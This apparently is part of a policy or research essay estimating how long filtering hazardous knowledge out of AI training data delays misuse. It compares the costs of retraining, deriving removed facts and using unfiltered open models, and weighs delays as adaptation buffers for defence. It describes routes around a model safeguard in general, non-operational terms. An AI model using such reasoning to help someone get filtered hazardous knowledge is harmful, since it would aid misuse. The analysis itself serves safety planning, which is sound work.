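The cheapest route can change over time. O'Brien and colleagues thought that assembling text to retrain a filtered model could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If it costs 20,000 dollars, retraining is cheaper today than a 50,000-dollar derivation of one fact, and the retrained model can recall the whole subject. If the cost of the text stays the same while derivation gets ten times cheaper every year, deriving a single fact becomes cheaper than retraining after about five months. For someone who needs 20 facts, retraining stays cheaper for about 20 months.

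One successful derivation can also end the barrier for everyone else. If the person who paid 50,000 dollars for the answer publishes it, the next person only has to find it. Public access therefore depends on the budget of the richest person willing to publish, which may be much larger than a typical user's.

A developer also can't promise that its filter will last two years without making assumptions about what other developers will release in that time. Someone who kept running the same filtered model might gain only from better chips. If chips improve by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a hundredfold barrier would last more than 11 years for that person. Someone who switches to newer models would overcome it much sooner, and even sooner if one of those models is unfiltered and can give the answer without deriving it.

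### When the answer is nothing, months or years

Filtering gives no protection against a user who has a cheaper route to the knowledge or enough money to derive it. The case that filtering is ineffective is strongest for established facts that large open-weight models already recall. It also holds for knowledge that follows from textbook science in a few steps, which even a filtered model can derive for a few dollars. For filtering to be ineffective in general, most of the knowledge developers remove would have to be of these two kinds, and nobody has shown that it is. The rarest facts are the most likely to fall outside both.

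A barrier that lasts only months is most plausible for a derivation that the best models have only just learned to do. The cost of that derivation would then be falling at the steepest rates on record, and a tenfold barrier would last about seven months. Several published views suggest short delays, although they concern AI capabilities in general and not filtered knowledge. Epoch AI expects most people to have unrestricted access to a new frontier capability within a year. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A delay of months requires that no cheaper route exists, that the user can check answers cheaply, and that progress on benchmarks carries over to a subject that no benchmark covers. Mathematics and code come closest to meeting the last two conditions, but answers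 in much of biology can't be checked cheaply.

The barrier could plausibly last years if models can't yet do the derivation, or if the barrier is high and the cost falls slowly. If the cost falls fivefold each year, a thousandfold barrier lasts more than four years, even if models can already do the derivation. The best candidates for such a long delay are facts that depend on measurements. The delay also lasts only as long as every developer of a large open-weight model filters the same subject. Tse and colleagues call filtering uniquely durable but don't estimate how long derivation would take. O'Brien says aggressive filtering "may work for a time", which could mean months or years.

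One filter can produce all three results, because a removed subject contains many facts. It may cause no delay for facts in older models, a year's delay for some that follow from general principles, and a decade's delay for a few that depend on unpublished measurements. How long the filter delays a harmful project then depends on which of these facts the project needs. If it needs all of them, the fact that takes longest to obtain determines the delay.

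### What a delay is worth

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse what happens as it gets cheaper to train a model to a given performance. In their model, money buys computation and algorithms turn computation into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h is the computation a dollar buys, and f_a is the performance that algorithms get from that computation. When either improves, more people can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. A dangerous capability therefore appears first at the largest developers, then at smaller companies and finally among individuals, by which time the largest developers have more capable models.

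Pilz and colleagues' model is about training, but falling inference prices have the same two effects. If prices fall tenfold a year, a derivation that costs 50,000 dollars today will cost 500 in two years, and 50,000 dollars will buy what would cost 5 million today. Defenders can use the cheaper inference too. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that the owners of the best models could use them to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

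This advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which was more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s, so latecomers could catch up with the leaders. A missing fact is an extreme case, because someone who has derived it gains nothing by deriving it again with a better model. A defender's better model helps only if it can solve a different problem, such as detecting or treating the harm, and Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. They therefore emphasise the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. They want developers to tell governments about such capabilities early, and they caution against publishing the weights of advanced models because doing so ends the critical period immediately.

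Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls a similar interval an adaptation buffer. This is the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its general availability, when society knows what is coming and can prepare. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which always requires the most computing power, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, which keeps getting cheaper. Keeping a fixed capability from terrorists indefinitely would be like controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

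Filtered knowledge is a fixed target in this sense. Toner supports limited measures that delay a capability's spread, and better forecasts of which capabilities are coming, because both lengthen the buffer. She doesn't discuss data filtering, but it would count as one of those delaying measures. Suppose a closed model can recall a hazardous fact today and open-weight models catch up in four months. Without a filter, the buffer is four months. If all the open models are filtered and it takes another two years before deriving the fact is affordable, the buffer is 28 months.

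The value of those two years depends on whether people use them to build defences. For example, misuse might cost 10 billion dollars a year without defences and 4 billion with them, and the defences might take three years to build. If misuse becomes possible today and work on the defences starts today, the losses over ten years are 58 billion. Delaying misuse by two years reduces the losses to 38 billion, a saving of 20 billion, if the work still starts today. If the work starts only when misuse becomes possible, the losses are 50 billion and the delay saves only 8 billion.

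Toner's examples of such work in biosecurity include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks earlier. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also want societies to reduce the harm that a given level of AI spread would cause. They expect controls on the development and spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and point out that such controls block beneficial uses too.

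There are several objections to relying on buffers. Toner accepts that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, and a finite delay won't satisfy anyone who thinks one attack is too many. A reader commenting below Toner's essay asked why governments shouldn't slow AI development itself if they can coordinate, since adaptation may not keep pace with an exponential technology. Toner also admits that a buffer may be too short. Several threats might arrive within a few years, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable, which in the lifetime formula would lower every barrier at once.

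Those who prefer lasting control have to explain how it would work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. A downloaded model depends on no equivalent material, so filtering may offer only a temporary delay. That delay is still worth having, but a government that treats it as permanent is likely to waste the time it provides.

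### The unknown that matters most

The next table starts from a derivation cost of $50,000 that falls tenfold each year and a budget of $500, so the barrier lasts two years. Each row changes only one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Range | Resulting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper route to the fact | Free substitute, or none | 0 or 2 years |
| Cost of one derivation today | 500 dollars to 5 million | 0 to 4 years |
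| Budget | 50,000 dollars to 50 | 0 to 3 years |
| Annual factor, finished tasks | 13 to 3 | 1.8 to 4.2 years |
| Annual factor, token prices alone | 40 to 1.67 | 1.2 to 9 years |
| Wait for a capable model | None to 3 years | 2 to 5 years |

Token prices alone give the widest range in the table, but they are the right measure only if the number of tokens per derivation stays constant. With the rates for finished tasks, the choice of annual factor changes the estimate of how long the barrier lasts by less than two and a half years.

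The range for the starting cost is arbitrary because no one has measured it. The true cost could be a few cents for a fact that follows in two lines from a textbook, or infinite for one that doesn't follow from anything the filter left in. No plausible error in the annual factor has such a large effect. Even if we knew the annual factor exactly, we couldn't tell without the starting cost whether a filter provides no protection or lasts indefinitely.

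Developers should still look for a cheaper route first, because the assumption that none exists is the easiest to test. They can ask existing open-weight models questions about the removed subject, and if those models reliably answer correctly, the other assumptions don't matter. If they don't, the most useful next step is to measure what the derivation costs. Even a rough measurement would help, because if prices fall tenfold each year, a tenfold error in the starting cost changes the estimated lifetime by one year.
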